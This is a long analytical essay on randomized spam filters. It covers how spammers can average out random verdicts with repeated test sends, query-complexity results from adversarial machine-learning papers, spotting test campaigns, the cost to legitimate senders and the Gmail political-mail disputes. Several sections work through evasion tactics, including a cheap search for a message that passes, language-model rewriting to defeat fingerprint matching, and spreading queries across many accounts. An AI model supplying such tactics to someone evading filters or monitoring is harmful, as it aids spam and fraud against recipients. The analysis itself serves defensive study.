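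Spammers who use other people's computers can't fully trust their delivery reports. Kanich and colleagues controlled relay points in the Storm botnet, and to hide their experiment they deleted the success reports for their own test accounts before these reached Storm's operators. Anyone who controlled the same relay points could have deleted other reports.

Delaying the verdict would slow a spammer's trial and error. Storm's operator apparently revised a message within hours. If a provider held suspicious messages for a day before delivering them, ten rounds of editing would take ten days, and the filter might have new training data by then. A spammer could test many versions at once, but would need more accounts or risk sending a conspicuous number of similar messages to each account. Legitimate messages that looked suspicious would also arrive a day late.

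A provider could avoid that delay by delivering the message at once and moving it to the spam folder later if other evidence turned up, such as complaints from the first recipients. A spammer who checked the seed mailbox immediately would see the message in the inbox, even if the provider later moved it. Checking later would be more accurate, but the test still wouldn't include the complaints that only the full mailing provokes. Moving mail late would still protect most people, judging by the pharmacy campaign. Only about 10% of the site's visitors came almost immediately after the spam went out, and another 10% took between a week and a month.

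## Whether repeated tests cancel the randomness

A filter that adds a random number to each score may put a message in the inbox today and send the same message to the spam folder tomorrow. A spammer with a seed mailbox can send the message many times and count how often it reaches the inbox. How much the spammer learns from the count depends on where the random number comes from.

### Fresh numbers and fixed ones

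Suppose again that the hidden number is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.0 and +1.0. The pills advertisement with "meeting" added scores 5.3, so it passes 35% of the time.

If the filter picks a new random number for every message, a spammer who sends this version 100 times to one mailbox will see about 35 copies in the inbox. If the filter instead calculates the number from the recipient's address and a secret key, all 100 copies go to the same folder, so the spammer learns nothing new after the first copy.

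| What the number depends on | How a spammer gets a new number | Where a version that passes one test will also pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh draw each time) | Resend the message | In a share of mailboxes equal to its pass rate |
| The whole text | Change any word | Everywhere |
| Important features of the text | Change an important feature | Everywhere |
| The recipient | Use another account | In mailboxes with favorable numbers |
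| The time | Wait for the next time window | Everywhere, until the window ends |

Calculating the number from the whole text stops a spammer from averaging out the randomness by resending the same message, but the spammer can still do it by making small edits. Adding "the" to one copy and "on" to another barely changes the score, but gives each copy a new number. The spammer can also stop at the first wording that passes. For a message that scores 5.3, this takes about three tries on average, and that wording then passes in every mailbox. A filter with a fixed threshold of 5.0 would have blocked every wording the spammer tried.

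To counter the averaging, Microsoft's patent suggests calculating the number only from the features that contribute most to the score. Adding or removing neutral words then doesn't change the number. A spammer who changes an important word changes both the score and the number, and can't tell from one verdict which change caused it.

The patent describes using features whose contributions are above a threshold, such as 0.01. Read literally, that leaves out good words, since their weights are negative. The number would then stay the same while the spammer added "meeting" and "attached", and the filter would treat this advertisement as a fixed filter with a slightly different threshold would. To prevent this, the calculation has to include strong good words too.

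Numbers that depend only on the recipient have a different weakness. A spammer with twenty accounts has twenty thresholds to test against, spread between 4.0 and 6.0. By sending one copy to each account and counting how many arrive, the spammer can estimate the message's score without resending anything. An operator can prevent this by calculating the number from both the recipient and the message's important features, so that an account's number changes whenever the spammer changes one of those features.

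Time windows slow down averaging but do little to stop a quick mailing. If the number changes every four hours, collecting 150 different numbers takes 25 days. But a spammer who finds a version that passes now can mail it before the window closes. IronPort attributed 80 billion messages a day to Reactor Mailer at its peak, and at that rate 10 million messages would take about eleven seconds.

### How many sends it takes to measure a word

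Suppose the filter uses fresh numbers, and a spammer wants to know whether an edit has raised a message's pass rate from 40% to 60%. The spammer sends the edited message n times and decides that the edit helped if more than half the copies arrive. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray, limits the chance of a wrong decision to e^(−nγ²/2), where γ is the gap between the two rates. Setting this equal to an acceptable error δ gives

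n = 2 ln(1/δ) / γ²

With γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, n is about 150. This bound is an overestimate, and an exact calculation for these two rates gives about 65. In either case, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of sends.

To test 10,000 words and keep the chance of any mistake at 5%, a spammer has to set δ to 0.05/10,000, which raises n to about 610 and the total to 6.1 million sends. Accepting a 5% chance of error on each word still requires 1.5 million. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for a mailing of 10 million, so with fresh randomness, compiling a complete word list this way takes far too many queries.

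For a spammer with only a few words to check, though, fresh numbers can make the filter easier to read than a fixed one.

| Version of the advertisement | Score | Fixed filter | Pass rate with fresh numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 | blocked | 5% |
| With "meeting" | 5.3 | blocked | 35% |
| With "attached" | 5.2 | blocked | 40% |
| With both | 4.6 | passed | 70% |
| With both, plus "regards", "Tuesday" and "minutes" | 3.9 | passed | 100% |

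The first three versions all get the same verdict from the fixed filter. When the filter draws fresh random numbers for each send, 67 sends are enough to tell a version that passes 5% of the time from one that passes 35%. The randomness thus lets the spammer roughly estimate a version's score from its pass rate, instead of getting only a yes-or-no verdict. Ranking the two good words is much harder because their pass rates are only five percentage points apart, but the spammer has little need to rank them.

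Resending is also a poor way to copy a whole classifier. *CREDIT* (2026), a paper on proving who owns a neural network, considers an attacker with a fixed number of queries who repeats each one to average out noise. Each repeat leaves one fewer query for new inputs, and the averaging did not meaningfully improve the attacker's copy. This is a stronger argument against resending than for adding noise, because a learning algorithm can also average out noise across many different messages. The result also doesn't apply to a spammer who has one advertisement and only wants to know how often it arrives.

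### Finding one message that usually passes

Most spammers can skip the measurements because they don't need to know exactly where the boundary is to evade the filter, as *Security Theater* (2018) also points out. They also don't need a message that passes a randomized filter every time. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful if it fools the classifier in the majority of attempts, which is a sensible standard for bulk mail.

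Suppose a spammer has 100 versions of an advertisement. One always passes the filter, and the other 99 pass 30% of the time. The spammer sends each version repeatedly, drops it as soon as one copy goes to spam, and can stop the search once a version passes 35 times in a row. A bad version takes about 1.4 sends on average to eliminate, so all 99 take about 141. A version with a pass rate below 80% would pass 35 times in a row less than once in 2,000 attempts, so even with 100 versions, the risk of picking such a version is under 5%. The whole search takes about 180 sends, compared with 6.1 million for the word list.

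The search works only if the candidates include a good version, which requires disguising the advertisement more heavily. In the table above, two good words were enough to pass the fixed filter, but the spammer needed five to pass every time with fresh numbers. For a spammer who wants certainty, the randomized filter works like a fixed filter with a threshold of 4.0. Adding three more words at the bottom of an email takes little effort if the spammer already knows some good ones.

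### Whether randomized filters provably need more queries

In *Classifier Evasion* (2010), Nelson and colleagues asked how hard it is to find a nearly optimal evasion of a randomized classifier when the attacker sees only its verdicts. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had recommended randomness, arguing that each verdict then reveals less, but nobody had proved that an attacker would need more queries.

Nelson and colleagues first had to redefine the spammer's goal, since "the cheapest message that passes" has no clear meaning when every message passes some of the time. They proposed minimizing

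cost(x) + λ · P(the filter blocks x)

where λ is how much the spammer minds being blocked. (Their printed formula has the probability of passing here, apparently by mistake, since it would reward a spammer for leaving the advertisement unchanged.) If each added word costs 1 and λ is 5, the best version in the pills example has two good words, for a total of 2 + 5 × 0.3 = 3.5. If λ is 30, the spammer does better with all five words, for a total of 5.

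One family of filters they asked about has a "fuzzy boundary", a band of fixed width in which verdicts vary. A simple example is a filter that adds fresh random numbers between −1.0 and +1.0, whose band runs from 4.0 to 6.0.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) answers part of the question. Suppose a method needs q queries against a classifier without noise, and the noise makes at most a share ρ of the answers wrong, with ρ below one half. The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority verdict. The total is then

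8q · ln(q/δ) / (1 − 2ρ)²

where δ is the added risk of failure. The proof concerns copying a classifier, but a majority vote works for any series of queries. First-N needed about 3,083 queries to find good words for the naive Bayes filter. If 10% of verdicts were wrong and δ were 5%, the formula would give about 425,000 queries, and if 40% were wrong it would give 6.8 million. In theory this is a minor increase, because a number of queries that grew polynomially still does. In practice, even the lower figure is four times the budget that Lowd and Meek considered reasonable.

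Attackers can often use far fewer queries than a majority vote requires. The same paper tested a method designed for noisy answers on a linear classifier with 64 features. With 40% of the answers flipped, the method recovered the boundary almost exactly in 36,546 queries, compared with about 1.8 million under the majority-vote formula. Without noise, a different method needed 900 queries.

The formula doesn't cover a fuzzy boundary. A message that scores exactly 5.0 passes half the time under fresh random numbers, so a majority vote over repeated tests can't settle whether it passes. Query attacks make many of their queries near that boundary. *Exploring Connections* also tested a defense that draws a new set of weights for every query from a range of accurate classifiers. The two attacks that had worked before failed against it because they chose inputs so close to the boundary that the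 answers were nearly random.

A cruder attack then succeeded by choosing inputs at random, adding up those with one label and subtracting those with the other. The errors largely canceled, and the total pointed in the direction of the weights. A rough copy took at most about 10,000 queries, and one a hundred times more precise took about 10 million.

A spammer can't send arbitrary points in feature space, but could put a random half of the candidate words into each test message and compare how often messages with and without each word arrive. Every message would then provide evidence about every word. This should work better for dozens of words than for thousands, because the effect of one word is hard to detect when thousands of others are also changing.

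*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. It assumes the attacker knows the learning method and the kind of data it uses, but not the training examples or the random choices made during training. Each yes-or-no verdict can at best halve the remaining possibilities. If an operator secretly picks one of 1,024 equally likely filters, and each attack works against only one of them, the attacker needs about 10 queries.

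In this setting, the operator makes the random choices once, when building the classifier, so resending a message reveals nothing more about them. But the minimum number of queries grows slowly with the number of possible filters. To force 3,000 queries by this argument, the operator would need 2³⁰⁰⁰ equally likely filters that differ in ways that matter to the attacker. Głuch and Urbanke showed that some classifiers have this kind of variety. In an artificial problem with two groups of points, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example required a number of queries proportional to the number of examples. They conjecture that linear classifiers are much weaker, because a modest number of measurements is enough to describe a flat boundary.

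So noise alone offers little provable protection when most answers are right by a clear margin, and a secret chosen in advance can offer more if it produces very different filters. Neither result shows how many queries a spammer needs to get close to the minimum cost when the boundary is fuzzy.

### Experiments with attackers who repeat their tests

Most experiments on repeated queries use image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got past many randomized defenses by adapting existing attacks to cope with noise, but they had access to the classifiers' internals. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) describes an attack that copes with noise in a similar way but needs only the classifier's verdicts.

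Simon-Gabriel and colleagues started from an existing attack that begins with a misclassified image and repeats three steps. It moves toward the original image by binary search until it reaches the decision boundary, tests small random changes to estimate which way the boundary slopes, and uses that estimate to step back to the misclassified side. One wrong answer during the binary search can send the attack far off course. They replaced the binary search with one that estimates how the probability of each verdict changes along the line between the two images, then calculates how many queries are needed given the noise.

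| Share of answers flipped | Original attack | Original attack, best of three votes | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

(The figures are the typical size of the change needed to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, so lower is better for the attacker.)

Flipping one answer in twenty made the original attack more than three times worse but had no visible effect on the adapted one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that several published randomized defenses offer "almost no extra robustness" against attackers who see only verdicts. However, they measured robustness by how much the attacker had to change the image. At high noise levels, the adapted attack could need a million queries, which took about a minute on a graphics card. A spammer would have to send a million emails to make that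 many queries.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) makes a simpler argument against drawing new random numbers for each attempt. If a classifier gets an input right with probability p on each attempt, it gets N attempts in a row right with probability p^N, which shrinks toward zero as N grows unless p is exactly 1. If the classifier reuses the same random numbers, repeating the input gives the same result. Lucas and colleagues call the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

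Randomized smoothing is a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. In tests, a version that used the same noise every time was more robust against repeated attempts than one that drew new noise each time, even when each vote included 100 copies.

The argument applies most directly to a spammer trying to reach a particular person. The table covers the "meeting" version of the advertisement, which scores 5.3.

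| Copies sent to each person | People reached with fresh numbers | People reached with numbers fixed by recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 35% |
| 5 | 88% | 35% |
| 10 | 99% | 35% |

A criminal sending a false invoice to one accountant would be willing to send it five times. A mass mailer who did the same with 10 million people would have to send 50 million emails to reach 8.8 million of them, and many recipients would get several copies and might report the emails.

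Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness isn't what makes these defenses work. Two of the three they tested were about as robust with fixed random numbers as with fresh ones, against attackers who could see their inner workings. The third, which uses an image generator to clean up each picture, fits their argument less well. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised the figure to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise, so this defense benefited from some variety but didn't need unlimited randomness.

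Randomness helped more in other experiments. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, found that randomizing both how a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) is trained and how it is used made it more robust on spam-filtering and network-intrusion data. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012), switching randomly between two spam filters again performed much better than using one, but the attacker calculated a single best change in advance and didn't learn from repeated tests. Pinot and colleagues' proof that mixtures can beat a single classifier also concerns an attack's average success, which matters more to a mass mailer than to someone who needs only one message to get through.

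A more recent experiment measured how much extra work averaging takes. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) attacked a network that classifies small photographs, using the network's scores. The attacker repeated each query 1, 5 or 10 times and averaged the results.

| Defense | Success with no repeats | Success with 5 | Success with 10 | Average queries, from no repeats to 10 |
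|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise added to the image | 57% | 77% | 83% | 48 to 1,829 |
| Larger random noise added to the image | 57% | 67% | 74% | 59 to 2,458 |
| Scores multiplied by a random number from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 41% | 43% | 10 to 362 |

(The query counts cover only successful attacks, so they partly reflect harder images that the attack could beat only by averaging.)

Averaging recovered much of what the attacker had lost to the added noise, but it required dozens of times as many queries. The last defense, which Dashtbani and colleagues designed, held up better, but it changes only the scores, not the label, so it would do nothing against a spammer who sees which folder a message reached. It might have been useful for Proofpoint, whose filter wrote its scores into email headers.

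Dashtbani and colleagues also showed that a distortion isn't safe just because it is fixed. They attacked an earlier defense that bends the scores into a wave, so that an attacker who is making progress sometimes appears to be losing ground. Their attack reversed direction whenever it got stuck, which raised its success rate from 46% to 81%. The wave followed a regular pattern that anyone could learn, whereas a number calculated from a message and a secret key does not, so the key matters as much as keeping the distortion fixed.

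Averaging repeated tests works the same way for email as for images if the tests are independent, but with email they often aren't. Sending a hundred copies of one advertisement can get its text listed in a shared spam database and damage the sender's reputation, so the pass rate may fall while the spammer is measuring it. Attackers can also change an image by tiny amounts in any direction, whereas spammers have to add or remove whole words. Both differences make careful measurement harder for spammers, but they have much less effect on the search that takes about 180 sends.

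### Watching for the tests

Randomness makes monitoring easier, because it forces spammers to repeat their tests, and repetition is easy to spot. A provider could look for many nearly identical messages going to accounts that receive little other mail, or for a small batch that is sent again a few hours later with minor edits. Against a fixed filter, the spammer might need to send only one copy of each version, which would be much harder to notice.

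*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on preventing attackers from copying classifiers, notes that monitoring systems for machine-learning services usually assume an attacker's queries look unusual, and that attackers can defeat them by using ordinary data or by spreading the queries over many fake accounts. Both problems apply to email as well. A spammer's test messages look like spam, but a large mail provider receives so much spam that a few hundred more messages hardly stand out.

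The number of accounts can be very large. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign disclosed by Anthropic, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts were used for more than 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, or roughly 670 per account. If a spammer spread the 6.1 million messages needed for a complete word list over 24,000 mailboxes, each would receive about 254. At $10 an account, the mailboxes would cost $240,000, which is probably more than the list is worth. The search for one good version needs only 180 messages. A spammer could send five to each of 36 accounts, and no sensible limit on individual accounts would catch that.

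A provider can still compare messages across accounts, since they all arrive at its servers. If 36 new mailboxes receive the same advertisement with slightly different endings, the similarity reveals the test, however few messages each mailbox gets. Spammers traditionally responded by adding random text, which changes a message's fingerprint but leaves the sales pitch recognizable. A language model can rewrite the pitch itself, so that no two test messages share more than a few phrases.

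Language models also let a spammer test a set of instructions rather than a single wording. The spammer can generate 150 different advertisements from the same instructions and count how many arrive. If 60% do, about 60% of the next 10 million advertisements written from those instructions should arrive too, as long as the test accounts resemble the recipients' and the filter doesn't change in the meantime. It hardly matters whether the hidden number is drawn fresh for each message or depends on the text, because every advertisement has its own text and so gets its own number. Numbers that depend on the recipient also average out if the spammer uses enough accounts.

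A spammer who varies the mailing gets only the average pass rate of the versions the instructions produce, while a single tested message might have passed almost every time. Some of the rewritten advertisements will also sell fewer pills. But the operator loses the repeated text that made the tests easy to spot, and has to look for whatever the rewriting leaves unchanged, such as the site the link leads to, the computers that send the mail, or the accounts that keep receiving it.

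## What these defenses cost legitimate mail

A hidden number that changes the verdict on a spammer's advertisement will also change the verdict on some legitimate mail. If the filter adds a number between −1.0 and +1.0 to a message's score and the threshold is 5.0, the verdict can change for messages that score between 4.0 and 6.0. Suppose 1% of legitimate mail falls in this band, and the filter blocks one in ten of those messages purely by chance. That adds one false positive for every 1,000 legitimate messages. Someone who gets 20 legitimate messages a day would lose about seven more a year.

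If randomness makes a filter block another 0.1% of legitimate mail, a rate of 1%, as in the Yahoo experiments, rises to 1.1%, but a rate of 0.1% doubles. Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate messages and a million spam messages, and losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as receiving spam, as Graham thought. The provider then has to stop at least 10,000 extra spam messages to make up for the 1,000 extra legitimate ones it loses. If its filter used to miss 2% of spam, that is half of what got through, or a twentieth if there is ten times as much spam.

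A randomized filter also delivers some legitimate mail that a fixed filter would block. The pharmacy's message about prescription pills scores 5.1, so the fixed filter always blocks it, while the randomized one delivers it 45% of the time. But more legitimate mail probably scores just below the fixed filter's threshold than just above it. If 0.8% of legitimate mail scored between 4.0 and 5.0 and 0.2% between 5.0 and 6.0, spread evenly within each range, the randomized filter would newly block 0.2% of all legitimate mail and newly deliver only 0.05%.

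### Who loses the mail

Suppose a charity's weekly newsletter always scores 4.6. A fixed filter delivers every copy, but the randomized one blocks it 30% of the time. Which subscribers miss it depends on how the hidden threshold is chosen.

| What the number depends on | What subscribers miss in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh draw each time) | About 16 of the 52 issues each, in no pattern |
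| The recipient | Every issue, for the same 30% of subscribers |
| The important features of the text | The same 16 or so issues for everyone, if those features change weekly |
| The time | Any issue that arrives in an unfavorable time window |

Filter errors are hardest to reproduce when the filter draws a new random number for each message. If a charity resends a blocked newsletter with a new subject line and it arrives, the charity may conclude that the subject line was the problem, even if only the new number changed the verdict. Microsoft wanted to confuse spammers in this way. The operator's staff can still explain the verdict if the filter records each number or calculates it from a secret key, but telling anyone that a message narrowly failed reveals that it is close to the filter's boundary.

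Some senders lose far more mail than the average. A study by EveryAction, which sells fundraising software, estimated that each 1% of mail sent to spam cost a nonprofit $1,225.73 per 100,000 addresses, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quarter of Nonprofit Emails End Up in Spam Folders, Study Finds* (2018). At that rate, an extra 0.1% would cost about $123 for a list that size, but a charity whose appeals scored 4.6 would lose 30% of them, or about $36,800.

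Per-user filters can also send the same newsletter to some recipients' inboxes and others' spam folders, often with good reason, since people disagree about which newsletters are spam. In principle, recipients can correct a personal filter. But WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, says in *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* that Gmail kept filtering candidates' emails even after campaign staff repeatedly moved them to the inbox. Iqbal and colleagues found in 2020 that Gmail did respond to such corrections. Gmail may have changed since then, or the campaign emails may have been subject to a block that users' corrections don't override.

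### The rules that providers publish

A shop that mails 200,000 customers before Christmas needs to know in advance what will get its messages blocked. Mailbox providers now publish some of the rules. According to *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026), Gmail and Yahoo have had requirements for bulk senders since 2024, and Microsoft has enforced its own since May 2025.

Media Cause, a marketing agency for nonprofits, describes three authentication methods as the minimum for reaching the inbox. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC sets what the receiving server should do if neither of these confirms the domain in the sender's address. Gmail and Yahoo also expect bulk senders to keep spam reports below 0.3% of messages. The new rules are the companies' own conditions, although Media Cause calls them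 "legal requirements".

Providers can safely publish these rules because knowing them doesn't make them easy to satisfy. A spammer can easily set up authentication for a new domain, but will find it hard to stop recipients from complaining. By contrast, adding good words to a message takes almost no effort, so spammers could use published word weights the same day.

The penalties differ too. Satish M reports that the rules haven't changed since 2024, but that since November 2025 Gmail has been rejecting more mail that breaks them. Rejection is harsher than the spam folder, but the sending server gets an error code, so the sender learns that something is wrong. The sender gets no notice when the content filter moves a message to spam.

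Following the published rules also doesn't guarantee that mail reaches the inbox. Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* reports data from the email company Validity showing that Gmail's inbox placement fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. Stricter enforcement of the old rules or a change in the hidden filter could explain some of the drop, and a sender whose mail stopped arriving that summer would have wanted to know which was responsible.

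### The dispute over political mail

In October 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The RNC said the problem stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail. It also claimed that it had targeted people who engaged with its emails and that Google's own data showed the RNC's spam rate was within the suggested limits (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*). According to the think tank AEI, Google called the allegation of discrimination "demonstrably false" and said many Gmail users were marking the RNC's emails as spam.

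An outsider can't easily dismiss either account. The timing of the change looks suspicious, but mail sent to people who open it should reach the inbox more often under any filter that learns from users. The low spam rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rarely report a message that is already in the spam folder.

The courts never had to choose between the two accounts. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2023, though he considered it a "close case", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and dismissed it again after the RNC added new allegations. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because filtering is a service Google provides to Gmail's users, and the RNC wasn't one of them. The court also thought making Google legally responsible to senders could discourage useful spam filtering. The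 January 16 ruling isn't a binding precedent, and no later decision appears to have revived the case.

In August 2025, after Targeted Victory complained about Gmail's warnings on WinRed emails, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to Google's parent company. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) told the company that blocking messages people expect from candidates might be an unfair or deceptive practice. He threatened an investigation but didn't announce one, and the FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over it since. Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark an email as spam, or whether an advertising agency sends a lot of mail that people mark as spam.

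The blocklist that Google blamed for the warnings came from SURBL, a Dutch company. SURBL removed WinRed on August 20, and Google announced on September 15 that it had stopped using SURBL's data, according to emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*. emailexpert accuses Google of giving up accurate data under political pressure. The spam-trap counts for WinRed's mail suggest that the data was accurate.

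But the senders had a legitimate complaint about secrecy. According to a news report quoted in Ferguson's letter, Google's support team acknowledged that WinRed links were the problem only after weeks of correspondence. WinRed says that more than 7,000 campaigns use its platform. A candidate who mailed only people who had signed up could therefore end up in spam because other campaigns had bought bad lists, and the candidate's own complaint rate would not reveal the cause. SURBL was more forthcoming. Its chief executive told Krebs on Security that he had offered WinRed the likely causes, and that WinRed only accused him of interfering with US elections.

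Spam filtering may have cost political fundraisers a lot of money. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, who found that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between June 30 and September 15, 2025. They also found an 83% drop on Outlook that spring. They estimated the total loss at 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million. That is about $823 per donation, a lot for a first gift made online, so the estimate presumably includes money the donors would have given later. A lost donation also doesn't prove that the filter made a mistake, because an unsolicited appeal can raise money and still be spam.

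The same difficulty affects comparisons between the parties. Townhall (2026) reports that a Republican-aligned project reviewed more than 12,000 political emails and found that 64% of the Democratic ones reached the inbox but only 46% of the Republican ones. The gap could reflect bias, worse Republican mailing lists, or both. Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* argues that a few companies hold unaccountable power over political communication even if their filters work properly, which I think is the critics' better argument.

 

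Since September 8, 2026, Google has let candidates, parties and political committees apply to its Verified Sender Program, which exempts their mail from Gmail's usual spam filtering. The program's terms are public, and Greenwood (2026) lists them in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. Senders must register with election authorities, pass identity and background checks, and use one verified address per campaign domain. A sender violates the terms if users mark more than 0.3% of its emails as spam over 14 days.

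Republican fundraisers welcomed the program, which gives political senders the predictability that other bulk senders lack. But Gudeman (2026) points out in *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know* that charities will compete with more political appeals for the same donors' attention.

### How operators can limit the harm

Operators can limit randomness to borderline messages. In its patent, Microsoft insists on this because users would be upset if the filter occasionally blocked obviously good messages or delivered obvious spam. Among other methods, it suggests multiplying scores by a factor such as 0.9 or 1.1. With a threshold of 5.0, that could change the verdict only on messages that score between about 4.5 and 5.6. Narrowing this range protects more legitimate mail but also makes the filter less confusing to spammers.

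An operator can also exempt senders the recipient has written to, or senders who have drawn few complaints over a long period. The charity's newsletter would then be exempt from the random filtering. The remaining errors would mainly affect mail from strangers and new organizations, such as a pharmacy writing to a customer for the first time. Spammers would also have more reason to break into exempt accounts.

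A recipient can recover a legitimate message from the spam folder if they look there in time. Microsoft also mentions marking a suspicious message, or challenging its sender, instead of deleting it. These measures help most with mail people are expecting, since someone waiting for a prescription, for example, will probably check the folder. People have no reason to look there for a job offer they don't know about.

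The harm secrecy does to honest senders is harder to reduce, because spammers would ask for the same explanations. TechFreedom, an advocacy group that supported Google in the RNC case, argues that courts aren't equipped to second-guess filters that keep changing and rely on probabilities. That is a fair objection to lawsuits over individual messages, but it doesn't rule out more informative notices. Google could have told WinRed's customers that a blocklist had flagged the link without revealing how much weight its filter gives any word. A spammer could respond to the same notice by switching to a new domain, but spammers can already check public blocklists.

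### Measuring the price

A provider that randomizes its verdicts can measure the harm unusually well, because chance alone decides which messages with the same score get through. Suppose the filter delivers 7,000 messages that score 4.6 and blocks another 3,000 with that score. If recipients who agree to review their mail judge 10% of the delivered messages to be legitimate, then about 10% of the blocked ones were legitimate too. Random blocking has therefore stopped about 2,700 spam messages and 300 legitimate ones at that score, a ratio of nine to one, which is slightly worse than Graham's standard of ten to one.

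This result is to be expected if the operator had already set the threshold where the two kinds of error balance. Lowering the threshold from there blocks more mail and raising it delivers more, and either change does more harm than good. Randomness around a well-chosen threshold therefore always makes filtering slightly worse against spam that doesn't adapt. It can help only by making spammers' tests less useful, so the provider also has to measure how spammers respond. It could randomize the filters of half its business customers for several months and compare how much spam and legitimate mail was sorted correctly in each half.

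The provider could test secrecy in a similar trial by giving a specific reason to a random half of the bulk senders it blocks and sending the others its usual help page. The informed group should fix more problems and draw fewer complaints per delivered message if explanations mainly help honest senders, but draw more complaints if they mainly help spammers.

Resolving the political dispute requires different data. An outside auditor with access to Gmail's records could compare how often Gmail marked Republican and Democratic mailings as spam when they had similar complaint rates, spam-trap hits and authentication. The auditor could publish any remaining gap without disclosing the filter.
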